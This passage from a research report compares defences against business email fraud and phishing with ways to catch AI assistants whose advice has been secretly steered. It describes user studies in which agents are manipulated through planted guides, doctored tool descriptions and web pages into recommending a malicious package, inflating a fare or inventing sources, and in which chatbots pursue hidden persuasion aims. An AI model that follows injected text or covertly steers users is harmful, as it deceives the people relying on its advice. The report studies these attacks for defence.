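| False alarm rate | 1 in 6,300 emails | 1 in 5.26 million emails |
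| Alerts that were real attacks | 11.7% | 98.2% |

Nearly nine in ten alerts from the header stage were false because attacks were so rare, even though an unfamiliar sender is thousands of times more common in these attacks than in ordinary email. Fewer than one email in 50,000 was an attack, so a million emails would contain at most 20. The header stage would catch them all but also flag about 160 legitimate messages.

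Most of those false alarms came from employees who used a personal or university address. Adding the content stage removed nearly all of them, because few people who write from a personal address also sound like a fraudster. Former employees still set off false alarms when they wrote from home to ask for their tax forms. The detector also missed a fraudulent email that asked about gift cards, because no attack in its training data had done so.

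The 96.9% may be too high, because the researchers found the attacks by searching for emails that used an employee's name with a different sender or reply address, which is also what the header stage looks for. Both the search and the detector could have missed other kinds of attack. To estimate such misses, the researchers examined five organisations that had reported at least one missed attack. Over a month, the detector caught 60 attacks there and missed five that customers reported, two of which impersonated someone outside the company.

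BEC-Guard was not designed to catch people who pose as outsiders, so the emails from the fake Quanta would have been outside its scope. Cidon and colleagues suggest extending it by learning the normal habits of outside correspondents. That might expose a lookalike address, but it would not help if a criminal had broken into the supplier's real account. The researchers discuss hijacked employee accounts separately, and say Barracuda's commercial product uses other methods to find them.

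### Call-backs and second approvers

A company can also use *out-of-band verification*, which means confirming a request through a separate channel that the requester does not control, without first deciding whether the email looks suspicious. This is usually done with a call-back. When a supplier asks for payments to go to a new account, an employee calls a known contact at the supplier, using a phone number from the contract or an old record, and asks whether the change is real. The number must not come from the request, because a criminal would supply their own.

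Who places the call also matters. The FBI includes fraud through phone numbers and virtual meetings in its definition of business email compromise, and warns that criminals can clone a voice to request a wire transfer. A call from someone who sounds like the finance chief is therefore another unverified request. In the Clorox case, the alleged impostor called the helpdesk, so the conversation did not verify the caller's identity.

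Two-person approval means that one employee prepares a payment and another must release it. It can catch a mistake or stop a dishonest employee, but it adds little against a convincing fraud if both people rely on the same email. The second person needs to check the request another way, such as against the supplier's existing record or with the executive whose name appears on it. The rule should also apply to every payment, not just those handled by employees in sensitive jobs. In a sample of attacks on 50 companies, Cidon and colleagues found that more than half of the recipients were neither senior executives nor employees in finance or human resources.

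The best evidence for independent confirmation comes from individual recoveries. In April 2025 the FBI learned that a city government in Oregon had sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI's recovery team had asked for a freeze on the same account a month earlier, after someone in Missouri sent $1.3 million to it for a house.

The wording of the email had not exposed the fraud, but the receiving bank knew about the freeze on the account and asked the city's bank to confirm the payment instructions. The instructions turned out to be false, and the city's bank recalled the money.

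Across all types of fraud, the FBI's team took up 3,900 cases in 2025 and froze 58% of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal. Fast action can therefore recover money, but the team handles only a small fraction of complaints, and the figure doesn't measure how well call-backs prevent fraud. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without a call-back rule, or count the false requests that call-backs stopped. Loss statistics don't include those requests, because a company that calls back and refuses to pay has no loss to report.

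The case for call-backs therefore rests more on how they work than on measured results. If called, the real Quanta could have denied changing its bank details, however convincing the email was. Changes of bank details are also rare compared with ordinary emails, so a company can check every one without first picking out the suspicious requests, although employees still have to follow the rule when they are busy. Companies also train staff to recognise phishing, but this depends on employees noticing something wrong, and these requests may show no sign of fraud.

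### When the sender is genuine

A fraudster's email has a false sender, and BEC-Guard examines an email's text only if the header shows signs of such impersonation. It would therefore let through an injected recommendation from the user's real assistant, which writes from its usual account, receives the replies, and has a long history of messaging the user.

Fraud from a hijacked account is a closer comparison. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, studied 113 million emails sent by employees at 92 organisations and found hundreds of phishing messages from hijacked accounts. The hijackers benefited from colleagues' trust in the account's owner and from the information in the mailbox. An attacker who steers an agent gains similar advantages, since the user trusts the agent and the agent can read the user's files.

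Methods for finding hijacked email accounts may not work for detecting manipulated AI agents. Cidon and colleagues list warning signs that include logins from suspicious internet addresses, new rules that delete outgoing mail, and sudden messages to people the employee rarely contacts. An attacker who manipulates an agent by planting text in a document does not need to log in to anything, and the agent keeps advising its usual user.

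Sender checks remain useful for the material an agent reads. If someone posing as Quanta emails an agent, a filter could compare the address with earlier correspondence and block the email before the agent reads it. This would not have stopped the companies that planted recommendations through summary buttons, because they were promoting themselves under their own names. It also would not stop a malicious support ticket sent from an employee's stolen account.

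Call-backs can verify some agent recommendations but not all. If an agent recommends sending a payment to a supplier's new account, the supplier can say whether the account is theirs. If the agent recommends moving the packaging contract to Supplier B because it is 8% cheaper, a call to Supplier B will only confirm the price. The purchasing department would learn more by getting quotes from companies the agent had not suggested.

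Phoning an executive about a fraudulent email works because the executive did not write it and can say so, but a user who questions a steered assistant is asking the same system that gave the advice, possibly with the planted entry still in its memory. A second approver who asks that assistant for its opinion has a similar problem. They would need information from elsewhere, such as who wrote the support ticket, and developers could build some of these checks into the agent itself.

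Injected recommendations may also take longer to discover than payment fraud. A supplier that does not receive its money will eventually ask for it. If a company switches to Supplier B on biased advice, it still gets its packaging, and the old supplier knows only that it lost the contract. Wider access to a customer database may cause no visible trouble until someone misuses it. By then, customer records may have been copied, and they cannot be recalled the way a bank can freeze stolen money.

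## Field trials of phishing and staff training

A call-back rule covers only certain requests, such as a change of bank details. For everything else, companies rely on employees to notice that something is wrong, and many train them to do so. A common method is to send staff simulated *phishing* emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link, opening a file or giving up a password, and to count how many people click. Researchers have studied these exercises on tens of thousands of employees, so there is fairly good evidence on which requests succeed and how much training helps.

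### The Phish Scale

A click rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the email was to recognize as phishing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to rate that difficulty. *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) bases the rating on two components.

The first component is a count of *cues*, observable features that may alert the reader or draw them in. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) lists 23 of them, including spelling mistakes, links that hide their real address, urgent language and a sender who poses as a colleague. Raters count every instance, so three spelling mistakes add three to the total. An email with fewer cues is harder to recognize as phishing.

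The second component, *premise alignment*, measures how well the email's story fits the recipient's work. In a finance department, a message about a missed payment has strong alignment and a call for papers on biotechnology has weak alignment. Raters give each of five elements an even score from 0 to 8 and calculate

$$\text{alignment} = E_1 + E_2 + E_3 + E_4 - E_5$$

Here *E*₁ is how closely the email mimics a workplace process, *E*₂ is its relevance to the recipients' jobs, *E*₃ is its fit with current events, and *E*₄ is how much recipients would worry about ignoring it. *E*₅ covers training or warnings that would help recipients recognise the trick. A total of 18 or more is strong, 11 to 17 is medium, and 10 or less is weak. Raters then look up the difficulty.

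| Cues | Strong alignment | Medium alignment | Weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (1–8) | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some (9–14) | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many (15 or more) | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Steves and colleagues compared an early version of the scale with seven exercises at NIST.

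| Subject of the email | Recipients | Cues | Alignment | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety notice from the director's supposed private address | About 70 | 7 | Strong | 49.3% |
| Warning about visits to forbidden websites | About 70 | 14 | Strong | 43.8% |
| Unpaid invoice | About 70 | 8 | Strong | 20.5% |
| New voicemail | About 70 | 11 | Medium | 11.6% |
| Valentine's card | About 5,000 | 13 | Weak | 11.0% |
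| Order confirmation | About 70 | 18 | Medium | 9.1% |
| Compromised security token | About 5,000 | 12 | Medium | 8.7% |

The three emails that the scale rates "very difficult" had the highest click rates. Some agreement was to be expected, because Steves and colleagues used the same click rates when setting the boundaries between few, some and many cues. A more useful comparison is between the website warning and the Valentine's card, which had almost the same number of cues. The warning, which fitted the organisation's rules and threatened disciplinary action, had four times the card's click rate.

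In a much larger test outside NIST, Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, sent one of 19 simulated phishing emails to each of 12,511 employees at an American financial technology company. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. The hard emails had both few cues and strong alignment, so this trial cannot show how much of the increase came from alignment alone. Difficulty explained less than 1% of the variation in who clicked, so the scale is useful for predicting a group's average click rate but predicts poorly whether a particular employee will click.

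An earlier NIST study, which collected data over four and a half years, suggests why the fit between an email and the recipient's work matters. According to Steves and colleagues, people tended to notice suspicious cues when an email's story did not match their work, but when it did, they noticed what made the email convincing and discounted or ignored those cues. For example, the unpaid-invoice email promised a Word document but carried a compressed archive, and an employee who pays invoices all day may be the least likely to question the difference.

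### Scoring the service-account example

The scale was designed for emails, but it can be applied to the invented recommendation to give a reporting program access to the whole customer database. These scores are one reasonable judgement, and they assume the reader is the database administrator who asked the agent why the nightly report was failing.

| Element | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mimics a workplace process | 8 | Administrators regularly grant access to programs |
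| Relevance to the reader's job | 8 | The reader manages the database |
| Fit with current events | 8 | The report failed last night |
| Worry about ignoring it | 4 | The report will keep failing |
| Training or warnings (subtracted) | 2 | Staff have learned about suspicious emails, not about agents' advice |

The total is 26, which is strong. If a stricter rater took two points off each of the first four elements, the total would be 18, which is still strong. The message has perhaps two cues, its resemblance to a work process and its lack of a greeting, so it rates as "very difficult" to detect on the scale.

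The honest version of the recommendation gets the same score on the Phish Scale. The scale measures how hard it is to recognise a message already assumed to be malicious, so it does not help anyone decide whether a message is malicious. Good workplace advice should normally have strong premise alignment, so strong alignment is not a signal of an injected recommendation. Premise alignment can, however, help an employer predict which injected recommendations staff are likely to miss.

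Premise alignment is also difficult to record in a collection of emails, because it depends on who receives them. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), a set of artificial company emails for behavioural and machine-learning research, uses several kinds of cue from the scale but leaves out premise alignment. A detector trained on its labels could learn about urgent language and links, but the labels would not show whether a request suited the recipient's job.

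### Authority, personal details and AI-written emails

Fit is only one reason people comply with phishing emails. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of research on simulated phishing, describes a workplace study by Williams, Hinds and Joinson in which signs of authority and urgency both increased clicks. Authority had the larger effect, although employees said they judged emails by things like whether the sender was genuine. In another experiment in the review, 37.3% of recipients clicked on an email containing a threat about course registration, compared with an average of 13.3% across all the emails tested.

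Language models make it easier to tailor phishing messages. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people with moderate knowledge of phishing to rate emails that a model had personalised using public social media data. The participants found these less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry collection. Among the 35 AI-written emails, those that seemed more personal aroused less suspicion (rank correlation −0.49), as did those with a more credible sender (−0.44). However, the participants knew they were rating emails, and a person who finds an email believable in a study may not act on it at work.

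The effect looks much smaller in data from a workplace. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a study of staff who had received continuous training, found a correlation of only 0.046 between personalised content and successful phishing. Part of the gap is probably because a single employee's yes-or-no response is a much noisier measure than a set of ratings. Combinations of features worked better, and emails that combined personal details with an appeal for help and an apparently internal sender were about 15% more likely to succeed than emails with none of the features studied.

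In a field trial, Czybik and colleagues sent AI-written phishing emails, personalised using web searches, to around 7,700 people and measured the clicks, according to *Engineered Persuasion* (2026). Clicks show whether a campaign works but not which details persuaded people. *Engineered Persuasion* therefore tests messages with increasing amounts of workplace information and asks people how they would respond and why.

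AI-written emails also make the cue half of the Phish Scale less useful. Rozema and Davis question whether the scale will remain useful when attackers can easily avoid bad grammar and other traditional mistakes. If most phishing emails have few cues, their difficulty will vary mainly with alignment.

### Three large trials of training

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed an eight-month randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an error page, while those in the other four groups who clicked saw training. The training was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either general or adapted to the email they had clicked on. Different employees received the emails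 in different orders, so the researchers could separate the effect of training from the difficulty of each email.

Training reduced the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email had a much larger effect: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. Nearly every employee has a reason to care about vacation, which is consistent with the idea of premise alignment, but only 7.6% clicked on an email about enrolling for benefits. By the end of the study, 56% of the employees had clicked at least once.

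The employees also had to complete general security training every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently someone had completed it and whether they clicked a phishing link.

An earlier trial found that training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. The company sent each employee eight simulated phishing emails and randomly assigned who would be offered a voluntary training page. Employees in the training group took a dangerous action, such as submitting a password, 2,730 times (roughly 4.6% of emails sent), compared with 2,155 times (roughly 3.7%) in the other group.

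False reassurance may explain the increase. In a later questionnaire, 43% of respondents who remembered the training page said seeing it made them feel safe. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so this explanation is tentative.

Warnings above the emails worked much better, cutting dangerous actions by about two-thirds. But the company put these warnings only on its simulated phishing emails, so every warning was correct. A real filter would also flag some legitimate messages, and employees might learn to ignore its warnings. Warnings beside an agent's answers would have the same problem.

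The ETH Zurich trial lacks data on the test most relevant to business email compromise, a fake request from the company's chief executive. The company planned to send one but cancelled the exercise after it confused staff.

Rozema and Davis tested training given before the simulated emails arrived. Of the employees who had watched lectures, 10.6% clicked, compared with 10.4% of those who had also done interactive exercises and 9.8% of an untrained group. These differences were not statistically significant. The untrained group had only 462 people, because the company needed most of its staff to complete the training on schedule.

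### Employees as a collective detector

A company does not need every employee to recognise an attack if one of them reports it quickly. Lain and colleagues tested this by adding a reporting button to the email program at the company they studied. About 10% of the reports of simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimated that a campaign reaching 100 people in a company of 1,000 would produce 8 to 25 reports, very probably including one in the first five minutes.

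On average, 68% of employees' reports were correct, or 79% if reports of spam also counted, but employees reported only about 9% of the simulated emails they received. The 68% appears to include reports of the company's own simulations. Of the 7,191 reported emails that were not part of the exercise, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or newsletters, so only about 18% were malicious.

The reporting system was still practical. Software assessed most reported emails and left about 1.5 a day for the IT staff. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and did so more often if they received confirmation that they had been right. In the last five months, their reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails.

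An early report helps only if someone acts on it before others click. Rozema and Davis found that, of 17 simulated phishing emails that drew both clicks and reports, nine were reported before anyone clicked. In those cases, the first report typically came about half an hour before the first click, so they suggest that software would have to respond to reports automatically.

### The case for training

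Supporters of training can fairly object that many employees in these trials never took it. In laboratory studies that found large benefits, volunteers often spent several minutes on the material. At UC San Diego Health, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions.

The format of training may also matter. Employees who had completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fall for a later phishing email than others in the interactive groups, while completing a static page brought no benefit. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the exercises taught people something. If the difference arose only because careful people were more likely to finish, those who finished the static page should also have done better. But finishing an interactive session required answering every question, so it may have selected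 for more careful people than finishing a static page did.

Training might also help most with the hardest emails. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, training was associated with a drop in clicks that was nine to ten percentage points larger for hard emails than for easy ones. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on the small untrained group, split across three levels of difficulty. An early result from the same project was much smaller in the full trial. Rozema and Davis (2025) wrote in *Does Phishing Training Work?* that interactive training increased reporting by 37%, but in the full trial reporting rose from 8.9% to 9.9%, which was not a significant increase.

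The benefit of phishing training may come mostly from reminding staff that phishing exists, in which case companies could get much of it with a short message. Ho and colleagues report that in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up by Lain and others, training produced a small improvement, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing future exercises did just as well.

Click rates are also an incomplete measure of what employees have learned. Rozema and Davis, like Steves and colleagues, point out that a company can lower its click rate by sending phishing emails that are easier to spot. The rate also doesn't measure how employees handle genuine emails, so an employee who never opened any email would get a perfect score. And the harmful step often comes after the click. In NIST's security-token exercise, 8.7% of recipients clicked, but only about a quarter of those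 entered their details on the page that opened.

Steves and colleagues think the request for a password made people suspicious because NIST's annual training had concentrated on not sharing passwords. The exercise had no untrained group to confirm this. In the ETH Zurich trial, about 73% of clicked emails led to the dangerous action, though the two exercises used different emails and counted actions differently. People may remember a rule about one specific action better than a long list of warning signs.

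### When the user asked for the advice

Fit also matters for advice from AI agents, probably more than it does for phishing emails. Someone writing one email for thousands of employees must guess what will suit them, and most recipients in these trials did not click. An agent already has the user's question. The administrator in the service-account example asked about a failing report, so advice about that report would fit.

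The click rates in these trials don't carry over to recommendations from AI agents. Clicking a link takes a second, whereas following a recommendation to change suppliers can take weeks and involve several people, which gives them more chances to notice a problem. But people are less wary of advice they asked for than of an unexpected email. None of the trials measured which of these differences matters more.

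Much of what phishing training teaches, such as checking sender addresses and links, would be of little use against harmful recommendations from an AI agent. Rules about actions would transfer better. An employee who has learned to check who needs wider access before granting it can do so whether the suggestion comes from an email, a colleague or an agent.

Collective reporting would also be much less effective. The real campaigns that employees uncovered in the ETH Zurich trial averaged more than 100 emails each, so one alert person could protect many others. An injected recommendation may reach only one user, who has to find it odd before reporting it. If a poisoned tool description affected agents across a company, the security team could instead search the agents' messages for identical advice to many people. The team would still have to investigate any matches, because uncompromised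 agents would also recommend the same supplier to everyone if it were the cheapest.

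## Experiments on people advised by a compromised assistant

Phishing trials measure how people treat unsolicited messages, whereas a few recent experiments gave people an assistant to work with, secretly steered its advice, and recorded whether they noticed. Most people did not notice, and some became suspicious. Few of these studies measured how often people doubt an assistant whose advice has not been steered, so it is less clear whether the suspicious people were reacting to the steering.

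### Nine tasks with a steered agent

Li and colleagues built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab and recruited 303 people online, most of whom used language models often. Each person completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing between job candidates, answering email or preparing a medical report. The researchers had planted something in the agent's documents, memory or tools that led it to give a bad result almost every time. After each task, they used a questionnaire to ask whether anything in the agent's output seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

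Three of the tasks involve recommendations like those an employer might worry about. In the software task, participants asked a coding agent which library to add to a project. A false developer guide in the agent's reference documents led it to suggest a malicious package whose name imitated a genuine one.

In the travel task, participants asked an agent to compare two ride services. The researchers had doctored the description of one service's tool so that the agent gave participants an otherwise sensible comparison with $10 added to the rival's fare.

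In the search task, a web page caused the agent to turn off its own search tool and invent the sources in its answer. The user only had to accept the answer for this attack to work, whereas advice to stop using two-factor authentication works only if the user decides to follow it.

Participants also received one of three warnings: a notice at the start, a reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious. They noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases with the notice, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. Fewer correctly described the attack, only 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert.

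The alert raised the share of people who noticed from 9.8% to 50% in the search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. People can quickly look up a source to see whether it exists, but to spot a wrong fare they have to find the real one.

Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it appears to be a share of completed tasks. Their results cover groups of 183, 60 and 60 people who did three tasks each, and the published percentages match 47 of 549 tasks, 36 of 180 and 45 of 180. They also report that 85 of the 303 people (28%) noticed an attack, which makes sense if each person had three chances to notice one.

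The group sizes are a bigger problem. Li and colleagues write that random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their results report groups of 183, 60 and 60. If people changed groups after assignment, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw. The rise from 8.6% to 25% is therefore weaker evidence for interrupting people than a properly randomised comparison would be.

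### Why technical professionals noticed less

People with technical jobs noticed fewer attacks than other participants under all three warnings.

| Warning | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside each answer | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 22.2% | 26.5% |

In the software task, none of the professionals noticed the malicious package, compared with 8.1% of the other participants. Li and colleagues think the professionals used their knowledge to judge the agent's output and assumed that the agent had worked properly. A developer who sees that a package works may not ask where the agent found the package's name. This resembles the phishing result that people discount warning signs when a message fits their work.

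The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With all three warnings combined, professionals noticed something in about 12% of tasks and other participants in about 15%, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the software task, the 8.1% would correspond to three people out of 37. Many of the tasks also had nothing to do with computing, so programmers had no special knowledge to apply. A safer conclusion is that technical knowledge did not visibly protect people.

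Participants who said beforehand that they were good at spotting AI mistakes noticed about as many attacks as those who were less sure. People who found the agent's answer inconsistent with their expectations noticed far more (24% against 7%), but they answered both questions after the task, so those who spotted a problem may just have reported it twice. One student described checking the first few results and trusting the rest if those were right, a habit an attacker could exploit.

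### Good security advice followed by bad

HAT-Lab mainly measured what people noticed, while *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) also recorded what people did. At the universities of Waterloo and Guelph in Canada, the researchers asked 15 people to use a security chatbot to help them set up a Windows laptop for working from home. None was a security professional, and all believed they were testing whether the chatbot was useful.

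For the first three of five tasks, the chatbot ran on a model trained to give sound advice. For the last two, the researchers switched to a model trained to give bad advice and reasons for it. They varied the order of the tasks, so six people received bad advice on each task.

Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Lit and colleagues report that people completed 16 of the 30 bad-advice tasks as the chatbot told them to. That total looks too low, since the eight who followed all the advice had two tasks each and would account for all 16. It may exclude tasks that people did not think they had finished.

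The researchers also classified whether each person trusted the advice, using a rating from one to five and, for ratings in the middle, the person's comments and actions. They could not classify every case.

| Task | The bad advice | Distrusted the bad advice | Distrusted the sound advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Firewall | Open two ports that should stay closed | 3 of 6 | 2 of 8 |
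| Antivirus | Run several programs at once | 2 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 4 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| Screen lock | Disable it, or set the longest delay | 5 of 6 | 5 of 8 |

The advice to run more than one antivirus program was more believable because it seemed to add protection. The chatbot explained that one program might catch a threat another had missed, and one participant called this "a smart move". Antivirus programs can interfere with each other, and the usual advice is to run only one. Participants could reject the idea only if they already knew that rule.

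The screen-lock advice traded a protection for convenience. Participants didn't need technical knowledge to see why a laptop holding customers' names and addresses should not stay unlocked, and only one of the six trusted the advice.

Advice to turn off the second login factor for warehouse staff resembles the screen-lock advice, so employees might question it more readily than a change of supplier. But the login advice addresses a real problem, because staff are locked out at every shift change. The laptop in the experiment had no such problem, so the study can't show how much a real inconvenience would have changed people's minds.

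Participants often followed advice they distrusted. One had little confidence in the firewall instructions but followed them because she had never configured one. Another asked the chatbot to justify its password advice, got no good reason, and still made a password from a person's name and a pet's name. People who don't understand a subject may doubt the advice they get but have no better alternative.

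The set-up made this worse, because participants had no internet access and were told to configure the laptop based on the chatbot's advice. One said he trusted the chatbot because he had been told to use it. An employee whose company supplies an assistant may feel similar pressure, but can usually search the web or ask someone.

The chatbot also gained trust because it usually directed people to the right place in Windows, even when it recommended the wrong value for a setting. One participant's trust rating rose after the chatbot told him to disable the screen lock, apparently because it had directed him to the right menu. People lost trust when they couldn't find a button it had described. A steered office agent would gain trust the same way, because nearly everything else it did for the user would be correct.

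### Sponsored books and hidden aims

Experiments on shopping come closest to vendor switching. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. Some used an ordinary search engine and others a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so readers would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time by chance.

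| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

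The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Most people who did sense persuasion could say which book the chatbot was promoting.

The chatbot that hid its aim persuaded a third fewer people than the openly persuasive one, but still many more than a neutral chatbot. People were about half as good at detecting the hidden persuasion as the open persuasion.

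The chatbots praised the sponsored books, and they also added doubts about the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. These last two tactics were the most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. The models picked their own tactics, so the association does not prove that the tactics caused the choices. When a chatbot was hiding its aim, it described the alternatives more fully but still cast extra doubt on them.

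A purchasing department could check whether an agent treats the options evenly. Salvi and colleagues could take any imbalance as a sign of steering because they had picked the sponsored books at random. But an honest agent that has compared three quotes has good reason to say more about the best one and warn about the others.

Asking for a more even comparison may also weaken the steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested models without human participants. It cites earlier research in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently favoured it. In its own tests, the best of four short requests users could add cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero across two OpenAI models. A table would not have helped in HAT-Lab's travel task, however, because the agent would have filled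 it in with the false fare.

The sponsored books were harmless, but *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied advice that would leave people worse off. Its 233 participants considered imaginary purchases or personal problems, rated four options, discussed them with an agent, and rated them again. One option suited the stated needs, and the other three would cause harm. One harmful purchase was a product with a low initial price and a subscription that eventually took it over budget.

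In the purchase scenarios, people moved towards a harmful option in 28.3% of cases after talking to a neutral agent, 61.4% after talking to an agent with a hidden aim, and 59.6% when that agent also had a list of psychological tactics. The paper's abstract instead gives 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with a hidden aim, but the gap is still large.

The tactics did not make the agent more effective, but they may have made its hidden aim easier to notice. In open-ended comments on the purchases, 28.9% of people advised by the agent with tactics mentioned an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose agent had only the hidden aim. Each group had only about 39 people, so this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, an attacker would do better to give the agent an aim and let the model choose the wording.

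### Labels, alerts and explanations

Telling people that the chatbot would promote some books did not protect them much. This warning and the "Sponsored" labels together lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments.

Warnings can also make people trust agents more. In HAT-Lab, people who saw the stronger warnings but missed the attack often reported this afterwards, and several took the warnings as a sign of a well-run system. One technical professional who hadn't noticed the attack said the alert made them feel safer overall.

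More specific explanations have worked better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that flags manipulative passages during a conversation, names the tactic and explains the agent's possible goal. They had 488 people seek advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim. Those who used the interface changed their beliefs 78% less in the direction the agent was pushing them than those who did not.

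An earlier round of 12 interviews helped shape the design. People read short tags attached to the messages but rarely used a side panel listing everything the system had detected, because they found it overwhelming. Smith and colleagues therefore removed the panel.

The 78% is the best result for any warning in these experiments, but it might not apply to office advice. The experiment measured a change in belief, whereas Salvi and colleagues measured a choice. The interface was also based on a list of 17 tactics, such as flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority, and the advice to give the reporting service access to the whole customer database uses none of them.

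A related experiment also suggests that counting tactics is a poor way to measure influence. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recorded how 1,035 people's beliefs changed while they talked to chatbots about everyday matters such as investing or loneliness. Some of the chatbots had hidden aims, either harmful or helpful. The researchers then applied four existing automated methods for scoring manipulation and persuasion, and the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved.

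Smith and colleagues also gave both groups a manipulative agent, so their experiment, like the ETH Zurich trial of email warnings, could not show how people would react to false alarms.

### How often people doubt honest advice

If people doubt injected recommendations more often than honest ones, their doubt is evidence that a recommendation was injected. Measuring the strength of that evidence requires the rate of doubt for both kinds of recommendation, which only some of the experiments provide.

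| Study and measure | Steered advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lit and colleagues: distrusted the advice | 61% | 19% |
| Sabour and colleagues, purchases: mentioned an ulterior motive | 13.2% to 28.9% | 0% |
| Sabour and colleagues, personal problems: mentioned an ulterior motive | 8.1% to 9.7% | 2.5% |
| Salvi and colleagues: reported bias | 22.3%, or 14.6% when hidden | About 10% |
| Li and colleagues: noticed something odd | 8.6% to 25% | Not measured |

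The comparison chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' study listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, so it was not entirely honest. HAT-Lab had no group with an honest agent. Some of its 8.6% may therefore be people who would have answered "unsure" about any agent, and the 2.7% who correctly described the attack are better evidence of detection.

When the chatbot hid its aim, people reported bias only about 1.5 times as often as with the neutral chatbot. If 1% of recommendations were injected, an employee's suspicion of one would raise the probability that it was injected to about 1.5%. With the gap in the study by Lit and colleagues, the probability would rise to about 3%. Even that might justify a quick check, but nearly all the advice that employees doubted would be honest.

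In the purchase scenarios, nobody suspected an honest agent. That result looks much better for human judgement, but it comes from about 40 people. Even if 5% of people suspected honest agents, a group of that size would quite often include none of them. Sabour and colleagues also counted only people who voiced suspicion without being asked, so their figures probably understate suspicion of every agent.

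Doubt can also be justified when nobody has steered the agent. Five of the eight cases in which people distrusted the uncompromised security chatbot concerned the screen lock, where it sometimes mistakenly suggested waiting 30 minutes or more before locking. Those participants were right to be wary, although the bad advice did not come from an attack. By contrast, most of the people who received the malicious antivirus advice found it reasonable.

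### Working alone, with little to lose

Almost all of these participants worked alone, and nobody lost anything by following bad advice. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary products. In the book experiment, only about a third of people kept their chosen book when they could swap it for a $1 bonus, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The share was similar whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them, so those it tried to persuade did not seem to feel cheated. But many participants clearly did not care much about the choice.

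High stakes did not make people vigilant in HAT-Lab. Participants rated the medical task as the most serious but noticed something wrong in only 7.3% of cases. They gave that rating after learning about the attack, and no real patient was involved, so a doctor might do better. A company choosing a packaging supplier would also take more care, and people might resist the agent for longer if the money were real.

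Short experiments may also overstate how careful people are. All the participants were using the assistant for the first time, whereas an employee may have used one successfully for months. One teacher in HAT-Lab used to think AI output needed double or triple checking, but said this assistant's output had been "just fine". A user who reached the same conclusion after a year of good advice would have better reasons for it, and would probably check even less.

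Colleagues could make people more or less likely to accept harmful advice. Someone who knew the usual rule about antivirus software could have corrected the participants who did not. A finance manager might remember that a supplier had performed badly, which the agent would be unlikely to mention. But colleagues who use the same assistant may receive the same steered advice, and an employee who hears it from two people could mistake that for independent agreement.

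## Red-teaming agents with requests that fit the task

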